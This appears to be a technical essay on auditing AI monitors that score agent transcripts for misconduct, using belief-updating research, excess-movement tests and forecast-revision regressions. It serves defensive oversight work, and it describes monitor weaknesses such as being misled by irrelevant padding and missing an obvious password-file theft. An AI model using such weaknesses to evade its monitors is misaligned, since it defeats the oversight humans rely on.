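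The researchers chose this range because earlier experiments had neglected its lower end. A survey of 21 papers covered more than 500 experimental treatments of this kind, and none used evidence that pointed the right way less than 60% of the time. Most had found underreaction.

The new experiment also found underreaction to strong cards, but it found overreaction to weak ones. The switch came at cards that were right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Participants treated very weak cards as if they were twice their actual strength. If S is the size of the log likelihood ratio, participants perceived a strength of roughly 0.88 × S^0.76. By that formula, a card that is right 55% of the time gets about 1.3 times its proper weight, and one that is right 95% of the time gets about 0.7 times.

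Augenblick and colleagues attribute this to imprecise judgments of how strong evidence is. When people are unsure, they guess closer to the usual strength, so they overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. In support of this, participants who did better on a short reasoning test made both errors less, and participants improved with practice. However, the experiment can't measure α, because everyone started at even odds, and odds of 1 raised to any exponent are still 1.

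The finding matters for monitors because most of a long transcript is weak evidence: an unusual file name, a slightly evasive comment, a command that could have been narrower. Suppose a monitor reads a transcript in 60 chunks. A clue appears in 55% of the chunks in bad transcripts and 45% of the chunks in good ones, and the monitor gives the presence or absence of the clue in each chunk 1.3 times its proper weight. If it starts with a probability of 0.10 that the transcript is bad and finds the clue in 36 chunks, it will report 0.72 when the correct figure is 0.55. Yet its average final report over all transcripts will be only about 0.11 instead of 0.10. The error is large enough to cause false alarms, but an auditor would need many transcripts to detect it from the average.

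With strong evidence, the risk is instead that the monitor underreacts. One chunk with a likelihood ratio of 19 should raise suspicion from 0.10 to 0.68. If the monitor gives it the weight that people gave to such cards, the score reaches only 0.45 and doesn't trigger an alarm set at 0.5. Overreaction raises the average and underreaction lowers it, so the two errors may cancel if an auditor pools all chunks. Sorting the chunks by strength before testing keeps the errors separate.

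Chunk length may also matter. When participants saw three cards at once, they gave the set less weight than a single card that justified the same conclusion. A monitor with the same tendency could overreact to a transcript it reads line by line and underreact to the same transcript in large blocks. This evidence is weaker, because every participant saw the single cards first and may have grown more cautious by the time they saw three together.

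Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern where large sums of money are at stake, in betting odds on more than 20,000 sporting events and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a goal or a day's trading, so they used the time left as a rough guide to signal strength, assuming that news is more informative closer to the outcome. Odds and option prices moved too much early on, when news was less informative, and too little near the end.

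### Details that carry no information

Some chunks provide no evidence, and a coherent monitor should ignore them. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people ignore such signals. Its 379 participants judged which of two people was responsible, or which of two urns was in use, and reported a probability after each of ten signals. Each signal had a 45% chance of favouring the true answer, a 30% chance of favouring the false one, and a 25% chance of being uninformative, meaning it was equally likely whichever answer was true. Participants knew these probabilities.

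In one version, the signals were clues in a story about thefts in a small town. Informative clues named a suspect. Uninformative ones gave details such as the theft of a rare coin collection or the mayor's offer of a reward. A second version kept the same story but replaced the uninformative clues with a message that there was no new information. The third used coloured balls, and the white ones carried no information.

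| | Story with details | Coloured balls | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uninformative signals that changed the belief | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of change after them | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| People whose answers best fit a rule of resetting to 0.5 | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

Many of these changes took people to exactly 0.5, even from beliefs far from it. Random reporting errors would not produce such a cluster at one number. The resets also appear to have lasted. When an informative clue followed a reset in the story version, people's next answer was on average 3.8 percentage points from the Bayesian update starting at 0.5, compared with 18.9 points from the update starting at their belief before the reset. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that the extra details made people doubt whether they understood the case, but they did not measure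 this doubt.

Older results were less clear. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which neutral evidence moved people's probability estimates towards 0.5, and a 2004 study that failed to reproduce the effect when people updated step by step.

Under the two-exponent rule, the story version gave an α of 0.58 and a β of about 2.2, so its participants both neglected their earlier beliefs and overreacted to new clues. These are averages over people who behaved very differently. Some reset their beliefs, which gives an α of 0 for that round, while others did not change their beliefs at all. The estimates come from log-odds, so how common the evidence is cancels out. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) describes how an analysis of ordinary ratings that omits this frequency can find base-rate neglect where there is none.

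A monitor that behaved like the people in the story version would do badly on agent transcripts, which are full of accurate but irrelevant detail. Resetting to 0.5 would raise suspicion without evidence if the monitor had been at 0.10, and discard well-founded suspicion if it had been at 0.95. The prompt in *Back to Basics* could encourage such resets, because it uses a score of 50 to mean that the monitor has no idea. Albertazzi and colleagues also note that someone can delay a correct conclusion by adding true but irrelevant facts. In their simulations, a reader needed a median of 74 signals to become 95% sure with the story details and 42 with the "no information" messages, compared with 40 for a perfect updater. A developer could try filtering out routine output or replacing it with a short note that nothing relevant happened, provided the filter can recognise what is irrelevant.

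### Do language models share these errors?

Repeating the card experiment with a language model would be simple, but the closest tests so far do not answer the main question. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models subtle, moderate and strong evidence about a patient's risk. The models changed their estimates more when the evidence was stronger. They also changed them more for signs of deterioration than for matching signs of improvement, by 4.8, 12.1 and 19.7 percentage points at the three strengths. These figures compare responses to bad and good news without comparing either to the correct update, so they cannot show whether the models overweighted the subtle evidence.

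*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) does compare models' updates with the correct ones, given by Bayes' rule. When advice contradicted a model's answer, the model's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the rule required. When advice agreed, the ratio was 1.095. That figure pools advisers of every level of accuracy, which hides any difference between weak and strong advice. If the asymmetry carried over to monitoring, it would add to the upward drift, because a warning sign contradicts a monitor's view when its suspicion is low.

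The evidence on α is better. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, recorded the probabilities twelve models assigned to various answers, then showed the models an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator. They estimated how much weight each model's original odds kept in its final choice. The correct weight is 1, and all their estimates were lower. On arithmetic problems, they ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. If a monitor gave its earlier suspicion a weight in that range, an empty chunk would raise its score from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.39. But choosing between one's own sum and a calculator's is not quite the same task as reading a transcript.

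Two other results suggest the same. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models overreacted to new experimental data, losing most of their earlier belief after the first update, and ruled out entrenchment in that setting. In the mock trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The order of the evidence affected their verdicts even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. The paper interprets this as models sticking to early evidence, but a low α would also produce a sharp fall after weak late evidence.

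The exponents may also change as a transcript grows. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates became smaller and less Bayesian over long games. An auditor who measures α and β on the first ten chunks therefore cannot assume the same values will apply at chunk three hundred.

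## Comparing how much a score moves with how much uncertainty falls

To measure the exponents α and β, an auditor has to know how strong each piece of evidence is. For real transcripts, nobody can say exactly how much more often an odd command appears in bad transcripts than in good ones. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that needs only the scores, whereas Robert Shiller's well-known test for excess volatility in share prices also needed data on dividends. A coherent monitor's score moves only in response to new information, so on average the monitor should also become more certain as its score moves. A score moves too much if it keeps swinging without settling, and too little if it regularly reaches near-certainty with hardly any movement.

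### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Movement, m, is the sum of the squared changes in the score:

m = (π_1 − π_0)² + (π_2 − π_1)² + …

The uncertainty of a score π is π(1−π). It is highest, at 0.25, when the score is 0.5, drops to 0.09 at a score of 0.10 or 0.90, and is zero at 0 or 1. Uncertainty reduction, r, is the uncertainty at the start of a stretch of transcript minus the uncertainty at its end. Excess movement is m − r.

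Suppose a monitor's score goes from 0.10 to 0.30, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.20.

| Change in score | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.0400 | −0.1200 | 0.1600 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0825 | −0.0600 |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.0625 | −0.1125 | 0.1750 |
| 0.40 to 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0800 | −0.0400 |
| Total | 0.1650 | −0.0700 | 0.2350 |

After four chunks, the monitor's score has changed repeatedly and is less certain than at the start. Once the auditor learns whether the transcript was harmful, they can add that label as a final score, 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful. With a final score of 0, movement rises to 0.205, uncertainty reduction becomes 0.09, and the excess falls to 0.115. With a final score of 1, the jump from 0.20 adds 0.64 to the movement, and the excess is 0.715. If 0.20 was the right probability, the expected excess is 0.8 × 0.115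 + 0.2 × 0.715 = 0.235, the same as before the label, because adding the label doesn't change the expected excess of a coherent score.

Augenblick and Rabin show that adding up the sizes of the changes instead of their squares would not work, because a coherent score that moves in tiny steps can cover any total distance by going back and forth. Some other measures work, including one based on entropy, but squares are the simplest.

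### Why the two are equal on average

The excess movement in a single step is

(π_{t+1} − π_t)² − [π_t(1 − π_t) − π_{t+1}(1 − π_{t+1})].

When this is multiplied out, the π_{t+1}² terms cancel, which leaves

2π_t² − 2π_tπ_{t+1} − π_t + π_{t+1} = (2π_t − 1)(π_t − π_{t+1}).

The algebra so far holds for any two numbers. If the score is coherent, the expected value of π_t − π_{t+1} is zero before the monitor reads the next chunk. At that point π_t is already known, so 2π_t − 1 is a fixed number. The expected excess is therefore zero at every step, and so is the expected total over any stretch of transcript. This holds whatever the evidence looks like and however strong it is.

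In the earlier example, where suspicion starts at 0.10, average movement and average uncertainty reduction are both 0.015. Movement minus uncertainty reduction is 0.166 in the 26% of transcripts where the score rises and −0.058 in the rest, so the average difference is zero.

The factor 2π_t − 1 is the test's instrument, a quantity known from the prefix that might predict the next change. It is negative for scores below 0.5 and positive for scores above, so excess movement is positive when scores tend to drift towards 0.5 and negative when they tend to drift away from it. Drift counts for more the further the score is from 0.5. If misconduct is rare and most scores are low, positive excess movement mainly means that scores rise too much.

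This test can catch a monitor whose average score never changes. The monitor described earlier, which scores only the latest chunk, has an average score of 0.10 after every chunk. On average, it is no more certain after the second chunk than after the first, so its uncertainty does not fall. Its score still switches between 0.308 and 0.027 in 32% of transcripts, so its average movement is 0.025, all of which is excess.

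A resolved transcript has its true label added as a final score, so uncertainty always ends at zero. Expected movement is then π_0(1−π_0), or 0.09 for a monitor that starts at 0.10. It is the same whether the monitor reads the transcript in ten chunks or sixty, so an auditor can compare monitors that read at different intervals.

The test also works for a monitor that divides its probability among several categories, such as harmless, careless and malicious. The auditor calculates movement and uncertainty reduction for each category, then totals each measure across the categories. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* uses this version for models' beliefs about which of many options is best.

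A forecast of severity is harder to test, because it has no natural scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster could commonly produce any series of such forecasts, however erratic, if the possible outcomes were extreme enough. Limiting the scale lets an auditor detect too much movement, but not too little. For example, if a coherent monitor forecasts a transcript's final severity on a scale from 0 to 10 and starts at 1, its expected movement can be at most (10 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 9.

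### What a single transcript can prove

An excess of 0.235 is weak evidence of incoherence, because a coherent score sometimes produces an excess this large by chance. To reject coherence from one transcript, an auditor needs a threshold for movement that a coherent score would rarely reach.

Movement is never negative, so it can exceed twenty times its expected value in at most one transcript in twenty. Otherwise those transcripts alone would raise the average above the expected value. The 5% cutoff is therefore 20 × 0.25 = 5 for a monitor that starts at 0.5, and 1.8 for one that starts at 0.10. Augenblick and Rabin lower these cutoffs to 2.69 and 1.64 by also limiting how much movement can vary. For a start at 0.5, a more complicated proof lowers the cutoff to 2.065, and their numerical work suggests the true value is about 1.31.

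In the harmless version of the example, the movement is only 0.205, far below the cutoff of 1.64. A score that kept swinging between 0.10 and 0.40 would have to change 19 times to pass that cutoff. The cutoffs are this high because they allow for the worst possible pattern of evidence. If the score starts at 0.5 and the evidence is a long series of signals that are each right 75% of the time, the correct cutoff is only about 0.65.

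No single transcript can show that a score moves too little. In the earlier example of an agent with a 1% chance of misconduct at each of 50 steps, the expected movement is 0.239, but the total movement on a clean transcript is about 0.003.

Similar limits exist for groups of transcripts, but they are far apart. Two hundred resolved transcripts that start at 0.5 have an expected total movement of 50, and an auditor can reject coherence only if the total is below 14.6 or above 85.4. With twenty transcripts, there is no lower limit.

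### Testing a batch of transcripts

The main test is much more sensitive, because it looks at the average instead of allowing for the worst case. The auditor calculates the excess movement for every step of every transcript, then works out

Z = √n × (mean excess per step) / (standard deviation of the excess per step),

where n is the total number of steps. If the scores are coherent and the sample is large enough, Z behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 rejects coherence at the 5% level. Since the expected excess is zero at every step, the auditor can pool transcripts with different lengths, tasks and starting scores, provided they are independent of one another.

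A large number of steps doesn't guarantee a large enough sample. A batch of only clean transcripts from the 50-step example gives a misleading result on this test, as it does on a test of the average change, because every step has a small negative excess. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using the test only if total movement across the batch is at least 3. They chose this figure by simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of possible score changes. With a minimum of 3, the test wrongly rejected coherence less than 10% of the time in 97% of the mixtures. A few extreme mixtures caused frequent errors even when total movement was above 5.

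A monitor for rare misconduct needs many transcripts to meet this minimum. Each resolved transcript contributes π_0(1−π_0) on average, so a monitor that starts at 0.10 needs about 34 transcripts, while one that starts at 0.001 needs about 3,000.

An excess of 0.01 is large if uncertainty fell by 0.01 but small if it fell by 0.25, so Augenblick and Rabin also report a normalised ratio, which is average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction. A coherent score has a ratio of about 1 in a large sample, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justifies. The ratio is useful only if average uncertainty clearly falls. In the example of four changes, uncertainty rose by 0.07, so the ratio would be a meaningless 0.165 / −0.07, or about −2.4.

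The proportion of bad transcripts also affects the average excess. Suppose half the transcripts in a test set are bad, but the monitor starts at 0.10 and the auditor does not reweight the transcripts. A coherent monitor then has an average excess of 0.054 after one chunk, nearly the same as the 0.057 that a monitor with β = 2 would have if the proportion were 0.10.

### The sign each updating error produces

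The table applies the four updating errors to one chunk, starting from 0.10, with the same exponents as before.

| Error | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 0.082 | 0.025 | 0.057 |
| Underreaction (β = 0.5) | 0.003 | 0.014 | −0.011 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 0.058 | −0.026 | 0.084 |
| Entrenchment (α = 2) | 0.008 | 0.076 | −0.068 |

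Augenblick and Rabin prove that after a single symmetric signal, overreaction and base-rate neglect always produce positive excess, and underreaction and entrenchment always produce negative excess, provided the starting belief is correct and isn't 0.5. For a series of signals with a starting belief of 0.5, they prove the same for overreaction and underreaction of any size. Their proof for base-rate neglect and entrenchment requires a strong bias, though their simulations suggest that milder biases have the same effect.

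An auditor can't tell overreaction from base-rate neglect by the excess alone, but can with the other two columns. Both faults make a monitor move more than a coherent one, but an overreacting monitor ends up more certain than the coherent one, while a monitor with base-rate neglect ends up less certain because it gives too little weight to its earlier estimates. Similarly, underreacting and entrenched monitors both move too little, but the underreacting one stays too uncertain and the entrenched one becomes too certain. To make these comparisons, an auditor needs to know how much a coherent monitor would have moved on the same transcripts. The auditor can work this out for staged transcripts by controlling how often each warning sign appears.

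The ratio is much more sensitive to some errors than to others. Augenblick and Rabin simulated twenty signals, each right 75% of the time, followed by the true outcome. For overreaction and underreaction, the ratio was close to β, at 1.27 when β was 1.25 and 0.73 when β was 0.75. Base-rate neglect had a much larger effect, raising the ratio to 1.14 at α = 0.95 and 2.44 at α = 0.75. For entrenchment, the ratio was 0.92 at α = 1.05 and 0.90 at α = 1.25, so it is almost no help in measuring how entrenched a monitor is.

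Adding the true label is part of the reason, because an entrenched monitor is often nearly certain of the wrong answer and the label then causes a very large final change. In the table's example, entrenchment produces an excess of −0.068 before the label and +0.011 once the label is included. An auditor who looked only at the total could mistake an entrenched monitor for one that overreacts slightly. Testing the reading steps separately from the final label avoids this mistake.

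### Error rates and power

Augenblick and Rabin compared their test with a drift test, which checks whether the average change is zero, and an autocorrelation test, which checks whether the previous change predicts the next one. They simulated 100,000 samples of 10, 30 or 100 belief streams, each starting at 0.5 and containing 100 signals. The table shows how often each test rejected coherence at the 5% level in samples of 100 streams whose signals were right 75% of the time.

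| Error | Excess movement | Autocorrelation | Simple drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Entrenchment (α = 1.2) | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Correct updating from a wrong starting belief of 0.6 | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The excess-movement test detected all four updating errors more often than the other tests did, but it needed a fair amount of data. It detected the first three errors only about a quarter of the time with 30 streams, and at most 13% of the time with ten.

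The false alarm rate was close to 5% except when evidence was very strong and samples were small. When each signal was right 95% of the time, the test rejected coherent beliefs in 35% of samples of ten streams and 15% of samples of thirty. Thirty such streams have a total movement of about 7.5, so the minimum of 3 does not prevent this.

The autocorrelation test in the table accounts for scores near 0 or 1 changing less than scores near 0.5. Standard versions that ignore this are unusable on probabilities, because with 100 coherent streams they wrongly rejected coherence between 67% and 100% of the time.

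These simulations favour the excess-movement test over the drift test because scores start at 0.5 and the evidence is symmetric, so the four updating errors don't change the average score. A monitor of rare misconduct starts much lower. If it starts at 0.10, the excess in the first step is exactly 0.8 times the average rise in the score, so both tests use the same information at that step. The excess-movement test has an advantage only later, once different transcripts have different scores.

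Augenblick and Rabin expect an autocorrelation test to work better than theirs when someone overreacts and then corrects the mistake straight away, and a drift test to work better when beliefs always move gradually towards the same answer.

### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin then applied the test to three sets of real probabilities.

| | Forecasters | Baseball algorithm | Betfair markets |
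|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 291 | 11,753 | 286,257 |
| Probabilities | 593,218 | 926,083 | 7,422,530 |
| Mean excess movement per change | 0.0137 | −0.00022 | 0.00036 |
| Normalised ratio | 1.20 | 0.931 | 1.046 |

The forecasters were 3,408 volunteers who estimated the chances of geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their estimates at any time. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. Their beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Many forecasters reacted to the same news, so Augenblick and Rabin adjusted the standard errors for correlation between people and between events. The excess was still clearly above zero.

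Forecasters who move their estimates too much seem to keep doing so. Among those who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. If a forecaster is coherent, past excess should not predict future excess. Random reporting errors also inflate movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain this result.

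After every play, the baseball algorithm from the website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning, based on how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. Its ratio of 0.931 means that its probabilities move slightly too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest three possible causes: baseball may have changed since the earlier games, some positions may have too few past games for a reliable estimate, or the algorithm's description of a position may leave out useful history. The second cause can't explain a ratio below 1 by itself, because having too few past games would make the estimates jump around and raise the ratio.

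Missing history matters most for monitors that carry forward a summary. In one hypothetical case, teams that lead 2–0 always win, and teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time. When a 2–0 lead becomes 2–1, an algorithm that uses only the current score lowers its estimate from 100% to 75%, even though a team that once led 2–0 is still certain to win. The sequence of estimates is therefore incoherent, although each estimate is calibrated.

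Betfair is an exchange where people trade bets, so its odds imply a probability that changes throughout a game. Augenblick and Rabin found that the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was 1.046 in Betfair data, and 1.012 when they left out very small bets. The deviation from 1 is tiny, but with more than seven million observations the test still rejects coherence. In a sample that large, an auditor learns more from the ratio than from the Z statistic.

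### When opposite errors cancel

A ratio near 1 can hide large errors. Augenblick and colleagues divided the games in the Betfair data into 24 time windows and calculated the average movement and uncertainty reduction in each. If beliefs were coherent, a line fitted to these averages would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For all five sports, the intercept was above 0 and the slope was between 0.81 and 0.95, which reflects the early overreaction and late underreaction described above.

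The overall figure can be misleading. Basketball's ratio over whole games was 0.99, the only one of the five below 1 and as close to 1 as any, but only because the two errors almost exactly cancelled out. Its slope was 0.81, the furthest from 1.

An auditor can look for the same pattern by testing early and late chunks separately, as long as they are sorted by something known beforehand, such as the chunk number. Augenblick and colleagues warn against sorting by how much uncertainty fell, because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only in expectation. Even a coherent score would fail the test if the auditor picked out the steps where its uncertainty happened to rise.

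### Expectations about wages

*How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports the largest ratio, using a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Respondents estimated the best job offer they might receive in the next four months and how likely that offer was to fall in each of six wage ranges, then answered again four months later. For 2,456 people, movement averaged 0.936 and uncertainty reduction averaged 0.181, a ratio of 5.18. Merging the six ranges into two raised the ratio to 5.66. People who had received a job offer between surveys did no better than those who had not.

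This is partly because many people changed their minds completely. Between 22% and 37% of them, depending on how this is defined, gave a wage range no chance in the first survey and considered it likely in the next. Brown and Chan estimate that reporting errors could explain the whole result only if the average person's first answers were wrong by a total of 116 percentage points across the six ranges.

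This is weaker evidence of bad updating than the forecasters' ratio of 1.20. Each survey asks about a new four-month period, so the answers don't all concern the same event. The test is valid only if each person's job prospects stay the same between surveys, and Brown and Chan could check this only for the group as a whole. The wage ranges also changed with each person's answers, so Brown and Chan had to fit a curve to the later answers to convert them to the original ranges.

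A wrong starting belief can also cause excess movement, even when the updating is correct. Brown and Chan give the example of someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance when it really has a 50% chance, and who then learns whether it happened. Average movement is 0.29 and uncertainty reduction is 0.21, so the excess is 0.08. A monitor with a wrong base rate would have the same problem.

### Errors the test misses

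At a score of exactly 0.5, the factor 2π_t − 1 is zero, so the next change has no excess, whatever its size or direction. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of beliefs that always rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.0625, so the test doesn't detect an error even though the rise is predictable. If a monitor is told that half its transcripts are bad and so starts at 0.5, the test can't assess how it reacts to the first chunk. Checking the average score after that chunk can detect a predictable shift.

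This comparison can also miss a steady upward drift in scores. Suppose a monitor's score rises by 0.02 with every chunk, only because the transcript is getting longer. At a score of 0.20, the excess is 0.012, because the score is moving towards 0.5. At 0.80, the same rise gives an excess of −0.012. If a batch contains as many high scores as low ones, the total excess can be close to zero. Separating steps that start above 0.5 from those that start below it reveals the drift.

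The test also does not penalise a monitor for ignoring evidence. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who misses a signal has the same beliefs as someone who never received it, and those beliefs can be coherent. A monitor that overlooks an obvious attempt to steal a password file can therefore pass if it updates properly on everything else.

Finally, the test measures drift relative to 0.5, but a monitor's suspicion score rarely settles there. If the score jumps to 0.40 after every unusual command and then predictably returns to a low baseline, the return counts as negative excess and can offset the jump.

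## Regression tests for drift and mean reversion

The excess-movement test multiplies each change in the score by 2π_t − 1, but the same reasoning works for any quantity an auditor can calculate from the prefix. A coherent score has an expected next change of zero in every situation, so the average stays at zero however the auditor weights those situations. Augenblick and Rabin give the general condition:

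E[f × (π_{t+1} − π_t)] = 0

Here f is the instrument. They define it as a function of past beliefs, but the law of iterated expectations allows it to be anything in the prefix, such as the chunk number or the kind of command the agent has just run. An auditor usually fits a regression,

next change = a + b × instrument + error,

and checks whether a and b are both zero.

Coherence allows large changes in belief, provided they are not foreseeable. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro studied revisions to early estimates of US gross national product. If an early estimate shows no growth over a quarter, one can be only 80% confident that the final figure will lie between −2.8% and +2.8%. They could not forecast the revisions and concluded that the statisticians were using the available information efficiently.

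### Average change and position in the transcript

The simplest instrument is the number 1, which gives every change equal weight and so tests whether the average change is zero. This test detects a monitor whose score drifts up by 0.02 per chunk, even when the excess-movement test misses the drift because high and low scores balance. It doesn't detect errors that cancel out by raising some scores and lowering others.

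It can also miss drift that reverses during the transcript. In the earlier example of overreaction (β = 2), the average score rises by 0.072 at the first chunk and falls by 0.052 over the next three, leaving a net rise of only 0.020. Using the chunk number as the instrument, or testing the first chunk separately, reveals the pattern.

The final length of the transcript is not a valid instrument, because the monitor doesn't know it while reading. In the earlier example of 10-step and 50-step transcripts, a regression on final length would count the doubling at the eleventh step as drift. The auditor can use length only if the monitor knows it from the start, for instance because the prompt states a fixed number of steps.

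### The present score

Using π_t as the instrument tests whether high and low scores tend to move in different directions. A positive slope means that high scores rise relative to low ones, as they do under entrenchment. A negative slope means that scores return towards −a/b, the level at which the fitted line predicts no change.

The monitor that scores only the latest chunk shows how this works. Its scores of 0.308 fall by an average of 0.173 at the next chunk, and its scores of 0.027 rise by 0.061. The line through these two points is

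average next change = 0.083 − 0.83 × present score.

The regression line crosses zero at a score of 0.10, which is the base rate. The regression therefore detects mean reversion and also finds the level to which the score returns. *Martingale Score* (He et al.) uses the same method, as does the excess-movement test, except that the latter fixes the level at 0.5.

An auditor might want to give each transcript its own intercept, since some tasks are riskier than others. This makes coherent monitors look faulty. A separate intercept has the same effect as subtracting the transcript's average score from the instrument, and that average includes scores the monitor had not yet produced. With two changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, the adjusted instrument is −Δ₁/2 at the first step and Δ₁/2 at the second. Multiplying each by the change that follows and adding the results gives

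−Δ₁²/2 + Δ₁Δ₂/2.

If the score is coherent, the first term is never positive and the second averages zero. In the example that starts at 0.10, the total averages −0.0076, so a perfect monitor's score appears to revert to its average within each transcript.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) warn in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that such biases are large when the instrument changes slowly. Their own instrument, the latest revision to an economic forecast, has almost no persistence from one period to the next, but a suspicion score is highly persistent. Fitting one intercept for the whole batch avoids the problem if the batch contains many transcripts.

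### The last change

When the last change in the monitor's score predicts the next one, a negative slope suggests that the monitor overreacts and then corrects itself. A positive slope suggests that it stays too close to its old score and spreads its reaction over several chunks.

Suppose a monitor moves its score only halfway to the correct value at each update. After a warning sign that should raise suspicion from 0.10 to 0.308, it reports 0.204. If the next chunk contains no evidence, it reports 0.256. This second change is half the size of the first. If the old score has weight λ in each update, regressing each change on the previous one gives a slope of λ.

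Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. He called a forecast weakly efficient if its errors and revisions were uncorrelated with its past revisions. In 50 of his 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, which means the forecasts absorbed news too slowly. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) considers pooling forecasts of different events to make the test more powerful when there are few forecasts. An auditor can pool transcripts for the same reason.

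A variance ratio applies the idea to longer stretches. If past changes do not predict later ones, the expected squared change over two chunks equals the sum of the expected squared changes over each chunk, so dividing the first by the second should give 1. The ratio is below 1 if the score tends to reverse and above 1 if it tends to continue in the same direction. For the monitor that scores only the latest chunk, the expected squared change over the first two chunks is 0.015 and the sum for the individual chunks is 0.040, which gives a ratio of 0.38. A ratio computed over more chunks can detect a slow reversal that a test using only the last change may miss.

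Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, used variance ratios of weekly US stock returns from 1962 to 1985 to test whether prices followed a random walk. They strongly rejected that hypothesis in the full sample and in every subperiod. Small companies' shares accounted for most of the result, but neither infrequent trading nor changing volatility fully explained it.

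Their widely used method lets the stretches overlap to get more information from a single series. Augenblick and Rabin point out that this is wrong for beliefs, because stretches that start later usually start with less uncertainty. In the 0.10 example, uncertainty is 0.09 before the first chunk and averages 0.075 after it, so the remaining movement in resolved transcripts should be smaller too. Statistical packages may still use the overlapping version. *Variance Ratio Test*, a page in the EViews manual, describes it as a popular approach. For suspicion scores, the auditor should compare long and short changes over the same stretch of transcript.

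### Forecast errors after a revision

An auditor who knows the true label Y can test the whole remaining error, instead of only the next change, by regressing Y − π_t on the latest revision, π_t − π_{t−1}. For a coherent monitor, the slope is zero. A negative slope means that revisions usually overshoot, and a positive slope means that they usually fall short.

After one chunk in the 0.10 example, the slope is −0.56 for the overreacting monitor (β = 2) and +1.17 for the underreacting one (β = 0.5). This regression also works when the starting score is 0.5, where the excess-movement test cannot detect an error in the first change. If the warning sign appears, the overreacting monitor moves from 0.5 to 0.941 when the correct score is 0.8. If the sign is absent, it makes an equal error in the other direction, so the average change is zero, but the slope is −0.32.

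Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed this regression for economic forecasts. In one of their models, only some forecasters receive new information in each period. The average forecast, F_t, then combines the fully informed forecast, E_t, with the previous average:

F_t = (1 − λ)E_t + λF_{t−1}

Solving for E_t and subtracting F_t gives

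E_t − F_t = λ/(1 − λ) × (F_t − F_{t−1}).

The outcome differs from E_t only by an unpredictable error, so the regression slope is λ/(1 − λ). The monitor that moves halfway has λ = 0.5 and a slope of 1. It raises its score by 0.104, from 0.10 to 0.204, and is still 0.104 below the correct score.

For average US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. This implies a λ of about 0.55, as if forecasters updated their information only every six or seven months. The delay shortened during recessions, and forecasters adjusted without any important delay after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Because delays can vary like this, an auditor should check whether a monitor that reacts slowly to small clues also reacts slowly to obvious ones.

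The slope alone does not explain why forecasts adjust slowly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that forecasts from a fully informed forecaster who dislikes changing a published forecast would follow the same equation. They think this is unlikely to explain their results, because consumers' expectations and those implied by financial markets show similar delays. A monitor that carries its old score forward could likewise have either missed the evidence or detected it but stayed too close to its previous answer.

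Coibion and Gorodnichenko also show why auditors should choose instruments before looking at the results. They tested past inflation, interest rates, oil prices and unemployment because earlier studies had found that these variables predicted errors in inflation forecasts. Each did so again, but only unemployment still had predictive power once the regression included the latest forecast revision. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated instruments on a coherent monitor, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Auditors can guard against this by confirming any discovery on a second batch of transcripts.

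### Why an average can underreact when its members overreact

Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on 22 series of professional economic forecasts, first for the average forecast and then for individual forecasters. The slope for the average was positive in 17 series, which indicates underreaction. When they pooled the individual forecasts, the slope was negative in 14 series, which indicates overreaction. For nominal GDP, the slope was +0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

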